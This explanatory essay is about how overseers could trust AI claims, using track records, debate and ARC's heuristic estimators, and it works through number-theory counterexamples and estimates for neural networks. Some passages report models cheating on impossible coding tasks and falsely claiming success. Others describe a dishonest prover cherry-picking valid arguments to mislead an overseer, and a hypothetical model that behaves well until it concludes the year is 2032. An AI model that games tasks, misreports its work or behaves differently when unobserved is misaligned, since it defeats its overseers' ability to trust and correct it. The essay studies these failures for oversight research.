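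Audits make more cases checkable, but not all of them. No audit can rule out a version of the hypothesis in which P fails only on questions that even experts can't settle. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of test cases for research on this problem: tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and finished research whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Both have known answers, so researchers would still have to infer whether the results apply to questions that no expert can answer.

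If we know how a process works, we can trust it after much less testing. Christiano gives the example of an automated mathematician that only outputs statements whose proofs have passed a proof checker. A few tests are enough to catch mistakes in its implementation, and it is designed to handle statements that people could verify themselves the same way as the rest. For a large network, a mechanistic estimate would provide some of this knowledge by deducing behaviour from the weights.

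### What 300 clean checks establish

If a heuristic is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance that 300 randomly chosen checks find no error is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if 300 checks find no error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n checks without an error put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level. Showing that a heuristic is wrong less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million checks without an error.

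The 95% describes how often the method misleads people, not the probability that this particular heuristic is good. If a company tests twenty heuristics that are each wrong 1% of the time, it should expect about one to pass 300 checks by luck.

The bound also applies only to the average over the cases the checks came from. Suppose nine of the 300 audited code changes involved cryptography. With nine clean checks, the upper bound on the error rate for cryptographic changes is still 28%. If such changes later make up half of the work, the overall error rate could be as high as 14% and still be consistent with the record. The bound carries over to future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the audited ones, and an AI that chooses which claims to make can change the distribution of future cases.

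### Two number patterns that fail

Some patterns in number theory have far longer track records than any AI model. The integral of 1/log t up to x, written li(x), is a good estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) recounts that Gauss found π(x) to be smaller than li(x) for every x up to three million, and conjectured that it always is. Büthe (2015), in *An analytic method for bounding ψ(x)*, confirmed the pattern for every x up to 10^19.

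The conjecture is false. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often, but his proof did not show where. According to *On the first sign change of θ(x)* (2014), π(x) first exceeds li(x) below 1.3971 × 10^316. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* shows that there are at least 10^154 consecutive integers near that size for which π(x) > li(x), but nobody has identified a specific x for which this is certain.

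An exact formula for π(x) explains why π(x) stays below li(x) for so long, but not forever. One term usually keeps π(x) below li(x). The formula also contains infinitely many waves, which come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The waves mostly cancel, and π(x) overtakes li(x) only where several hundred of them nearly line up. Mathematicians learned this by understanding the formula, and checking more values of x would not have revealed it.

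The second pattern concerns a running total M(x) over the whole numbers up to x. The total goes up by 1 for each product of an even number of different primes (including 1 itself) and down by 1 for each product of an odd number of different primes. Numbers divisible by a square greater than 1 are skipped. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that M(x) always stays between −√x and √x once x is greater than 1. *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (Hurst, 2016) calculated M(x) for every x up to 10^16. Beyond the first few dozen numbers, M(x) stayed within 0.571√x of zero, well inside the conjectured limits.

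Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. Hurst improved their result by showing that M(x) rises above 1.826√x and falls below −1.837√x infinitely often. In *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, Kim and Nguyen (2025) proved that the first counterexample is below exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. An earlier team had fitted a growth law to computed values of M(x) and predicted a first counterexample near exp(5.15 × 10^23). The exponent in the new bound is about 26,000 times smaller, so the prediction now looks wrong too.

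Other patterns with long records do hold. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, and every zero that people had computed did. The Mertens conjecture, a stronger claim, would have implied it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians have used several proof checkers to verify Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both conjectures had passed every numerical test, and only proofs could show that the Riemann hypothesis was true and the Mertens conjecture false.

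"π(x) is less than li(x)" is still an excellent rule of thumb. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated in 1994 that exceptions make up about one in four million values of x, on a scale that gives equal weight to each factor of ten. An overseer can rely on the rule for a single x that nobody chose for a reason, but not if the comparison must hold for every x or if an untrusted prover chooses x.

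### From easy problems to harder ones

An AI company that can check only easier problems may train a model on those and hope that it stays reliable on harder ones. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how well this works. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that one team found that training on easy problems prepares models for hard test questions almost as well as training on hard ones, while others found that hard training problems work better.

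Those experiments mostly relied on human ideas of difficulty and split the problems into two or three groups. Kordi and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, so that the model's chance of answering the question correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)), and sorted each benchmark into ten groups from easiest to hardest. Then they fine-tuned seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other groups.

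The models improved most on questions close in difficulty to the ones they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups but much worse on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model less accurate.

How hard a problem was for the models had little to do with how hard people find it. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. An overseer who checks the problems that people find easy may therefore check some that are hard for the model and skip some that are easy for it. This makes it hard to predict from such experiments how a model will do on problems that people cannot check.

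The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easier planning problems improved results on harder ones with every method tested except plain fine-tuning. The best method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model's better attempts at a problem relative to its other attempts. But when the test presented the same procedure in a different form, training had almost no benefit or made results worse. A model that has done well on short problems may therefore also do well on longer ones of the same kind, but its record may be little evidence of how it will do on a problem that has the same logic in a different form.

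In all these experiments, the researchers had the answers to the hard questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a model generalises to a task that nobody can evaluate. For example, a company might want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest, and train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model can predict their results perfectly and still be bad at designing the experiments. The company would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge the experiments the model designs.

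Models already behave differently on tasks they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. An overseer who had only seen a model correctly report success on tasks it could do would have no warning of this behavior.

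### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Debate could produce a different kind of track record, made up of a judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies how well debaters can learn from such verdicts when nobody tells them the true answers. Each round is a debate about one debater's yes-or-no answer to a question. At the start, the debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be using.

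A proposer can win nearly all its debates and still be wrong much of the time. In the paper's example, the debaters face the same question in every round, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. The first makes the judge give the true answer, whatever the opponent says. The second makes the judge give whichever answer the opponent supports. If the opponent always supports the proposer's answer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument wins every debate, so it never changes either. This start occurs a quarter of the time. On average, the proposer gives at least T/4 wrong answers over T rounds but loses no more than 1.5 debates.

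Under the usual scoring, this useless opponent counts as optimal because the score is based on the worst case, where the proposer has an unbeatable argument and every opponent loses every round. Penalising the opponent only for losses it could have avoided gives it a reason to challenge the proposer, and the average number of wrong answers in the example falls to at most 1.5. But in another example, opponents who follow the new scoring can still produce wrong answers in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

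When cooperating debaters use fixed, non-random strategies and the judge never errs, the lowest limit they can guarantee on their mistakes is d, the debate learning dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force by choosing the questions and any verdicts that fit one of the possible rules. If the judge errs in k rounds, debaters who use randomness can keep their mistakes to at most 16kd on average. For some sets of rules, every strategy makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd.

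This is much worse than ordinary online learning, in which the learner receives a label after each prediction and its error rate approaches the share of wrong labels. With d = 10 and a judge who errs in 1% of a million debates, the limit of 16kd is 1.6 million mistakes, which is more than the number of debates and so guarantees nothing. A judge who is right 99% of the time may therefore train a model that is right much less often.

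Even with a perfect judge, the guarantee limits how many mistakes the debaters make but not when they make them. If d is 3, a model that has answered a million questions correctly may still make all three mistakes later.

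## Heuristic arguments that a machine can evaluate

An overseer who trusts a track record still has no reason to believe any particular claim. Mathematicians often have a reason to believe a claim long before they can prove it, in the form of a short argument that gives a best guess. The guess is good unless the argument overlooks some structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that a program could evaluate such arguments, much as a kernel checks proofs. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment.

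A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". The proposed program, a heuristic estimator, takes a quantity X and a set Π of heuristic arguments, and always outputs a number, written G(X | Π). If X is a yes-or-no claim, the number is a probability. With no arguments, the program outputs a default number.

The estimator takes a set of arguments because a later argument can overturn an earlier one. A valid proof settles a question on its own, but if Alice gives a reason to think a claim is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to combine the two. Nobody has yet written a satisfactory general estimator, so the proposal is still a research problem, with some tests for judging a solution.

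### Counting twin primes

Heuristic arguments rely mainly on the presumption of independence. Unless an argument includes a relation between X and Y, the estimate for XY is the estimate for X times the estimate for Y.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same goes for x + 2. It is extraordinarily hard to prove how often both are prime at once, so the default is to multiply:

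probability that x and x + 2 are both prime ≈ 1/ln x × 1/ln x = 1/(ln x)²

This gives roughly N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for every x up to a billion gives a more exact figure of 2.59 million pairs.

Some relations between x and x + 2 are easy to notice. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but only 1/3 for x and x + 2, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime p contributes a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², and the product of all the factors is about 1.32. The corrected estimate is 3,425,000 pairs, and the true count is 3,424,506.

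The number theorist who confidently estimated how many rare primes lie below a 100-digit bound could offer an argument like this. For twin primes below 10^100, it gives a count of about 2.5 × 10^95. An overseer could then check every step except the assumption that no important relation is missing.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they were judging their own arguments.

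### Certain and wrong

The same reasoning can give probability 1 to a falsehood. The default probability that x and x + 1 are both prime is again 1/(ln x)², and these probabilities add up to infinity over all x. If the pairs are also independent of one another, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them consist of two primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

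The probability allows for chance, which makes the count in a short range unpredictable. For example, the simple estimate for the range between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one pair of twin primes, but there are four. The probability does not allow for a relation that nobody has mentioned, and such a relation can change the whole answer.

Christiano and colleagues show both effects with Fermat's equation. Take a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ with b no larger than a. For each a, the left side can take a different values between a⁴ and 2a⁴, and about 0.19a fourth powers lie in the same range. If these two sets of numbers are unrelated, the chance that any solution exists is 2.8%. Further arguments then move the estimate:

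| Argument | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None beyond the count | 2.8% |
| A direct check finds no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another, so solutions come in families | 1.4% |
| Both sets of numbers cluster near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only remainders 0 and 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

These revisions are modest, and the conclusion that there is probably no solution is right. For cubes, the simple count wrongly gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is special because every large solution comes from a smaller one by a fixed formula. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

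A heuristic argument can also be right where a respected conjecture is wrong. In 1769 Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The simple count predicts infinitely many such sums, though rare ones, and mathematicians found the first in 1988.

### Six properties of a good estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have:

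- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- It is linear, so G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- It respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments Π contains.
- Adding an irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change the estimate.
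- It presumes independence, so G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π) if nothing in Π is a reason to think X and Y are related.

Even the requirement of linearity rules out some natural estimators, such as one that takes proofs of upper and lower bounds and outputs the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint is then 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the four estimates add up to 2. But the products always add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0.

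The best candidate in the 2022 paper, cumulant propagation, has every property except respect for proofs. It works through a calculation step by step, keeps track of averages, correlations and higher-order relations, and treats any relation that no argument mentions as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the arguments show that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z. If no argument mentions X and Z, cumulant propagation treats their covariance as 0, and the estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

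1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. For relations among many variables, Christiano and colleagues knew of no similar repair that a computer could carry out quickly.

### A circuit with three inputs

Logic circuits are a simple setting in which to test an estimator. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random bits. The following circuit reproduces the numbers in an example from Christiano and colleagues. It has inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, and XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ:

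- s = z₁ XOR z₃
- u = (z₁ OR z₂) AND s
- v = (z₂ OR z₃) AND s
- output = u XOR v

By default, an estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Each OR is then 1 with probability 3/4, and s is 1 with probability 1/2, so u and v are each 1 with probability 3/8. The estimated probability that the output is 1 is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64. Only two of the eight possible inputs, (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), give an output of 1, so the true probability is 2/8, or 16/64.

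The estimate is too high because u and v share an input, s. A heuristic argument can correct for this by considering each value of s separately. If s is 0, then u and v are both 0 and so is the output. If s is 1, then u and v are each 1 with probability 3/4, and if we assume by default that they are independent, they differ with probability 3/8. The new estimate is 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64, which is much closer to the true value.

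Two more relations make the answer exact, but the estimate gets worse on the way:

| Relation pointed out | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30/64 | 14/64 |
| u and v both depend on s | 12/64 | 4/64 |
| They also both depend on z₂, and are both 1 if s = z₂ = 1 | 8/64 | 8/64 |
| When s = 1, z₁ and z₃ must differ | 16/64 | 0 |

For a circuit this small, trying all the inputs is easier. Heuristic arguments become useful when the output is 1 extremely rarely. Telling a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 random trials. But if an argument shows that the output is 1 only when 256 seemingly unrelated bits are all 1, we can estimate the probability as 2^−256 without running any trials. If another argument shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate rises to about 2^−255.

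### When a prover chooses the arguments

The third row of the table shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give a simpler case. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1. With no evidence about which, the estimate for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

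This happens occasionally by chance in an honest search for arguments, but a dishonest prover can make it happen every time. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the only way to find a value is to compute it. The true sum will usually be within a few hundred of zero. A prover can compute all the values, then submit proofs for only the 5,000 or so that are +1. The estimate rises to about 5,000, even though every proof is correct.

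In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues find that some obvious remedies fail. One is to let a second debater submit arguments on the other side. Suppose there are 9,000 values, of which a third are +2 and the rest are −1, so the true sum is 0. If each debater can submit 1,000 values, the estimate is +1,000, because each argument for a high sum moves it twice as far as an argument for a low one. Proven bounds don't help either. The paper constructs a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but whose estimate swings from nearly −1 to nearly 1 and back for as long as people keep submitting new arguments.

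An overseer therefore can't accept heuristic arguments from an untrusted prover the way a kernel accepts proofs. A kernel can check a proof without knowing who found it or why, but an overseer judging heuristic arguments also has to know how the prover selected them. If the overseer picks at random which 1,000 values the prover must compute, the selection no longer favours either side. But this works only for quantities that split into parts the overseer can list, and the overseer can't list a relation like the one between x and x + 1 until somebody notices it.

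Christiano and colleagues think the problem may affect only badly behaved quantities, such as long sums of unpredictable terms. The number of twin primes seems different, since any argument that changed the estimate much would be a major discovery in number theory. Their formal goal for such cases is an estimator for which some argument π keeps the estimate close to a value μ, whatever misleading arguments accompany it. An untrusted prover could then safely supply π. No rival argument could keep the estimate close to a very different value, because an estimator given both arguments would have to output a number close to both values. μ could still be wrong if the true value depended on a relation nobody had found. No known estimator meets this goal across a wide range of problems, and Christiano and colleagues say that a form of cherry-picking that worked on every quantity would put the whole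 project in doubt.

Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) still listed cherry-picked arguments as an unsolved problem. It mentioned penalising an argument for each computation it contains, so that a list of 5,000 computed values would score worse than a short explanation. This would help people search for good arguments, but it wouldn't stop a bad one from misleading the estimator.

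### Errors that an estimator could predict

The 2024 paper's main proposal is that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. If the available arguments show that an estimate is probably too low, the estimate should have been higher.

The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no other information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the 20 digits is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the exact answer, 78.

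Christiano and colleagues tried to state the principle in two equations. The first, iterated estimation, concerns a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ contained in it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

When only the digit for √101 is known, the best estimate of what the next estimate will be is the current one, 90.5. The other equation, error orthogonality, is

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

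where Π₁ and Π₂ are also contained in Π. It means that nobody could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of an earlier estimate of X.

Both equations are too easy to satisfy. A programmer could make the estimator recognise any question about its own estimates and return the answer the equation requires, without making it better at estimating anything else. The equations also require the estimator to analyse its own code, so they put few limits on its answers to simple questions.

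Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version without self-reference. They pick a probability distribution over problems and a quick predictor X, and require the estimator's error, multiplied by X, to average zero over the distribution. Linear regression can combine several predictors in a way that meets this requirement, but only if we know how strongly the predictors correlate. One natural problem is to estimate the average product of many related random variables. In this problem, finding the correlation between two simple predictors can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. An approximate method exists, but it can be extremely slow when two predictors are nearly identical.

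The permanent of a table of numbers shows another difficulty. To compute it, take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For large tables the exact calculation is hopelessly slow, but independence assumptions give quick estimates:

- If the choices in different rows are unrelated, the estimate is 10.5.
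- If the choices in different columns are unrelated, it is 12.
- If the choices ignore rows and columns altogether, it is 12.5.

A natural way to combine them is 10.5 × 12/12.5 = 10.08, which is very close, but this method fails the accuracy requirement. Linear regression meets the requirement but can give a negative estimate for a table with no negative entries, such as a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight zeros.

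Christiano and colleagues consider the choice of distribution the greatest weakness, because it is arbitrary and an estimator should not need a distribution. They still think a good estimator would satisfy some version of the principle, but they have not found a version they are satisfied with. The earlier properties are too weak by themselves. For example, a method for logic circuits based on linear programming is linear and respects proofs, but uninformative arguments change its estimates.

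### Does every coincidence have a reason?

An overseer who relies on heuristic estimates needs some hope that, when an estimate is badly wrong, somebody could find an argument that corrects it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar idea the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

The principle has some historical support. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are slightly more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians later explained this by starting from the natural expectation that primes and their powers, taken together, split evenly between the two remainders. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied patterns now have such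 an explanation, even where nobody has a proof.

In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC made the principle precise as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Suppose such a circuit takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random-looking circuit each would have a 2^−n chance of giving an output that does too. About 2^n of them would be expected to do so, and the chance that none would is about e^(−2^n), which is less than one in 10^444 for n = 10.

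The conjecture is that a verifier running in polynomial time can tell such circuits from random ones with the help of a short piece of advice. It has two conditions:

- For every circuit with no matches, there is some advice of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The second condition is much weaker than soundness against a prover. It covers only random circuits, so a prover who designs the circuit might still get the verifier to accept one that has matches.

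Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Refuting it would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a fast program could test for matches directly and the conjecture would be true. A proof would show only that the advice exists, and an overseer might still be unable to find it. As ARC notes, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code except what the program does. Whoever scrambled a circuit could explain it by handing over the original and the random choices used, and a verifier could check this by repeating the scrambling. Someone with only the scrambled circuit couldn't reconstruct the explanation. For trained models, ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it. ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such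 structure, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### The Liouville function and the Riemann hypothesis

A heuristic argument can rest on an assumption that mathematicians later prove, at least in part. ARC gave an example in 2026 using the Liouville function λ. The value λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ(n) for n up to 2^30, about a billion.

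For its estimate, ARC assumes that λ averages zero and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so the default estimate is 0. If someone computes m of the values, the new estimate is their sum divided by 2^30, because the other values still count as 0. An ordinary sample average would be the sum divided by m, which is a good estimate only if the other values resemble the computed ones.

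Mathematicians proved long ago that λ averages zero in the long run. ARC wrote that the lack of correlation was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis exactly as it is stated in Mathlib.

By a classical result, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the sum of λ. For every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that, for every N,

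|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ C·N^(1/2 + ε)

The sum of N independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, is typically about √N in size. So the sum of λ can't grow much faster than it would if the values were independent. For N = 2^30, √N is 32,768, which would put the average within about 0.00003 of zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee this figure, because it doesn't specify the constant C.

The bound also limits correlations between values of λ, but only on average over all pairs. Squaring the sum gives N plus the products λ(i)λ(j) for all pairs of different numbers i and j. Since the square is not much larger than N, these products must average close to zero. This is enough for ARC's estimate of the sum, but it doesn't imply that the neighbouring values λ(n) and λ(n + 1) are uncorrelated, which is a case of Chowla's conjecture. For example, the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … has a sum that never exceeds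 1, yet each value determines the next. The theorem also doesn't protect the estimate from a prover who submits only the values that are +1.

Treating such signs as coin flips would also have correctly predicted that the Mertens conjecture is false, even though its track record suggested it was true. The sum of N coin flips goes beyond √N repeatedly if the flipping continues for long enough, even when about 39% of the numbers are skipped, as they are in Mertens' running total.

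### Where the random model of the primes fails

The Riemann hypothesis also supports a random model of the primes over long ranges. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andreas Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set that contains each number x independently with probability 1/ln x. The count for such a set would stray by a similar amount.

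The model can fail over short ranges. It predicts about (ln x)² primes in an interval that starts at x and has length (ln x)³, and the ratio of the actual count to this prediction should approach 1 with probability 1 as x grows. In 1985 the number theorist Helmut Maier (not the Andreas Maier above) proved that this ratio does not approach 1 for the real primes. No matter how large x gets, some of these intervals contain at least a fixed percentage more primes than predicted, and others at least a fixed percentage fewer. The same is true for any exponent above 1 in place of 3.

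Small primes are the cause. In a block of ten numbers that starts just after a multiple of 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), such as 211 to 220, only the first number can be prime, because each of the others is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The next block, such as 221 to 230, has four numbers that aren't divisible by any of these primes. An average block of ten has about 2.3. Blocks of the first kind therefore contain less than half as many primes as the model predicts, and blocks of the second kind contain about 75% more. Helmut Maier used the product of many more primes to get a weaker form of this effect in much longer intervals.

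These intervals are rare, like the exceptions to π(x) < li(x), but a prover could deliberately choose them. The failure has a reason, as the no-coincidence principle requires, and an argument about small primes corrects the estimate. But Maier's theorem came nearly fifty years after Cramér's model, and anyone who used the model in that time would have been certain of something false.

Mathematicians now use Cramér's model mainly for questions about long ranges, but Christiano and colleagues point out that mathematicians decide when to use it case by case, by informal judgement. A heuristic estimator would need a precise rule. Christiano and colleagues reject a rule that lets an argument prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, because whoever chooses the property could reach any conclusion they liked.

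## Estimating a neural network's behaviour without sampling it

Heuristic arguments can estimate a neural network's average output, much as they can estimate the number of twin primes below a billion. Estimating this average is a good test of long chains of heuristic assumptions, because researchers can measure a small network's true average by brute force and compare it with the estimate. ARC has worked towards such estimates since 2025, aiming to beat random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results.

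### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a program that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Suppose the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million. All three then hold for one input in 10^18, so an overseer who tests random inputs would need about 10^18 of them to expect one catastrophe. An overseer who understands how the conditions combine can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

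The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence. If one hidden feature of the input triggers all three conditions, the catastrophe happens for one input in a million, which is a trillion times the estimated rate.

Tiny probabilities of bad behaviour matter because they can grow once people start using a model. In *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Convincing evidence of that date is very rare in tests but will be everywhere in 2032. A tester could write fake newspaper articles from that year, but the model might notice a wrong detail, such as the name of the president.

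As a remedy, Hilton proposes low-probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of a precisely defined event that is too rare to sample. The tester then needs only a way of generating documents that would very occasionally produce a convincing forgery, for example by filling in the president's name at random. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail, and the bad behaviour starts when all three are active. An estimator that works from the weights could detect this danger even if no test document activates all three.

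### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some estimator can do at least as well as sampling in about the same time, given a good explanation of the particular network. Write θ for the network's parameters, π for the explanation, c for a question about the network, and M_θ(c, x) for its output when the rest of the input, x, is random. The estimator G must satisfy

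𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × 𝔼_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over random questions. The right side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The estimator may take at most a constant multiple of the time needed for those runs, and the explanation's length may be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. The estimator must also be mechanistic.

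ARC's first version of the principle had no c, so an explanation could satisfy it by stating the right answer. Now c is a random question, and a short explanation can't contain the answers to all the questions. But the guarantee is now an average over questions, so it doesn't cover a question that somebody picks because the estimator gets it wrong.

ARC expects the explanation to be about as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, but only the estimator has to use it. Most other research on the internals of neural networks aims for partial explanations that people can understand.

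"Mechanistic" means the estimator never assumes that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. As in ARC's estimate for the Liouville function, unexamined cases keep their default value. Suppose the default is 0 and the estimator tries 100 of a network's 2^n possible inputs. If the network outputs 1 on all of them, the estimate of its average output is 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1. If the network always outputs 1, the explanation has to include the reason. The same rule applies inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume the correlation holds on others.

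ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It suggests a rough test, which is whether the method avoids random sampling, but this can give the wrong answer. ARC allows a mechanistic estimator to choose at random which cases to examine. And a program that examines the first hundred cases and extrapolates from them uses no randomness, but isn't mechanistic. Whether a method is mechanistic depends on the assumption that connects the examined cases to the estimate, and nobody has a formal test for that.

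Matching sampling's accuracy would not be enough to reveal the catastrophe that depends on three conditions. With time for a billion runs, the inequality allows a typical error of about 3 × 10^−14, some 30,000 times the true probability of 10^−18. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. Sometimes there is no structure left to exploit. If a circuit's output depends on ten input bits in a way that looks random, the estimator has to try all 1,024 combinations, and with time for only 512 it does only slightly better than sampling.

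### Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed estimator works on multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights, then applies a simple function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's width is n, and its depth L is the number of hidden layers.

The estimator uses cumulant propagation, the method from 2022 that treats any relation nobody has pointed out as zero. Cumulants are summary numbers for a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The second-order version works as follows:

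1. Start with the inputs, which are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply by the weights. The new means and covariances follow exactly from the old ones.
3. Treat each neuron's value as Gaussian, and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU.
4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is positive and by the probability that the second is positive.
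5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then apply the final weights and report the means.

For example, a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1 has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 after ReLU. If two such neurons have a covariance of 0.1 before ReLU, step 4 estimates their covariance after it as 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258.

Step 3 is exact in the first layer, because a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. From the second layer on, each neuron adds up ReLU outputs, which aren't Gaussian. The sum is still nearly Gaussian if the layer is wide and no small group of terms dominates it. Each of these later layers therefore adds a small error to those carried over from earlier layers.

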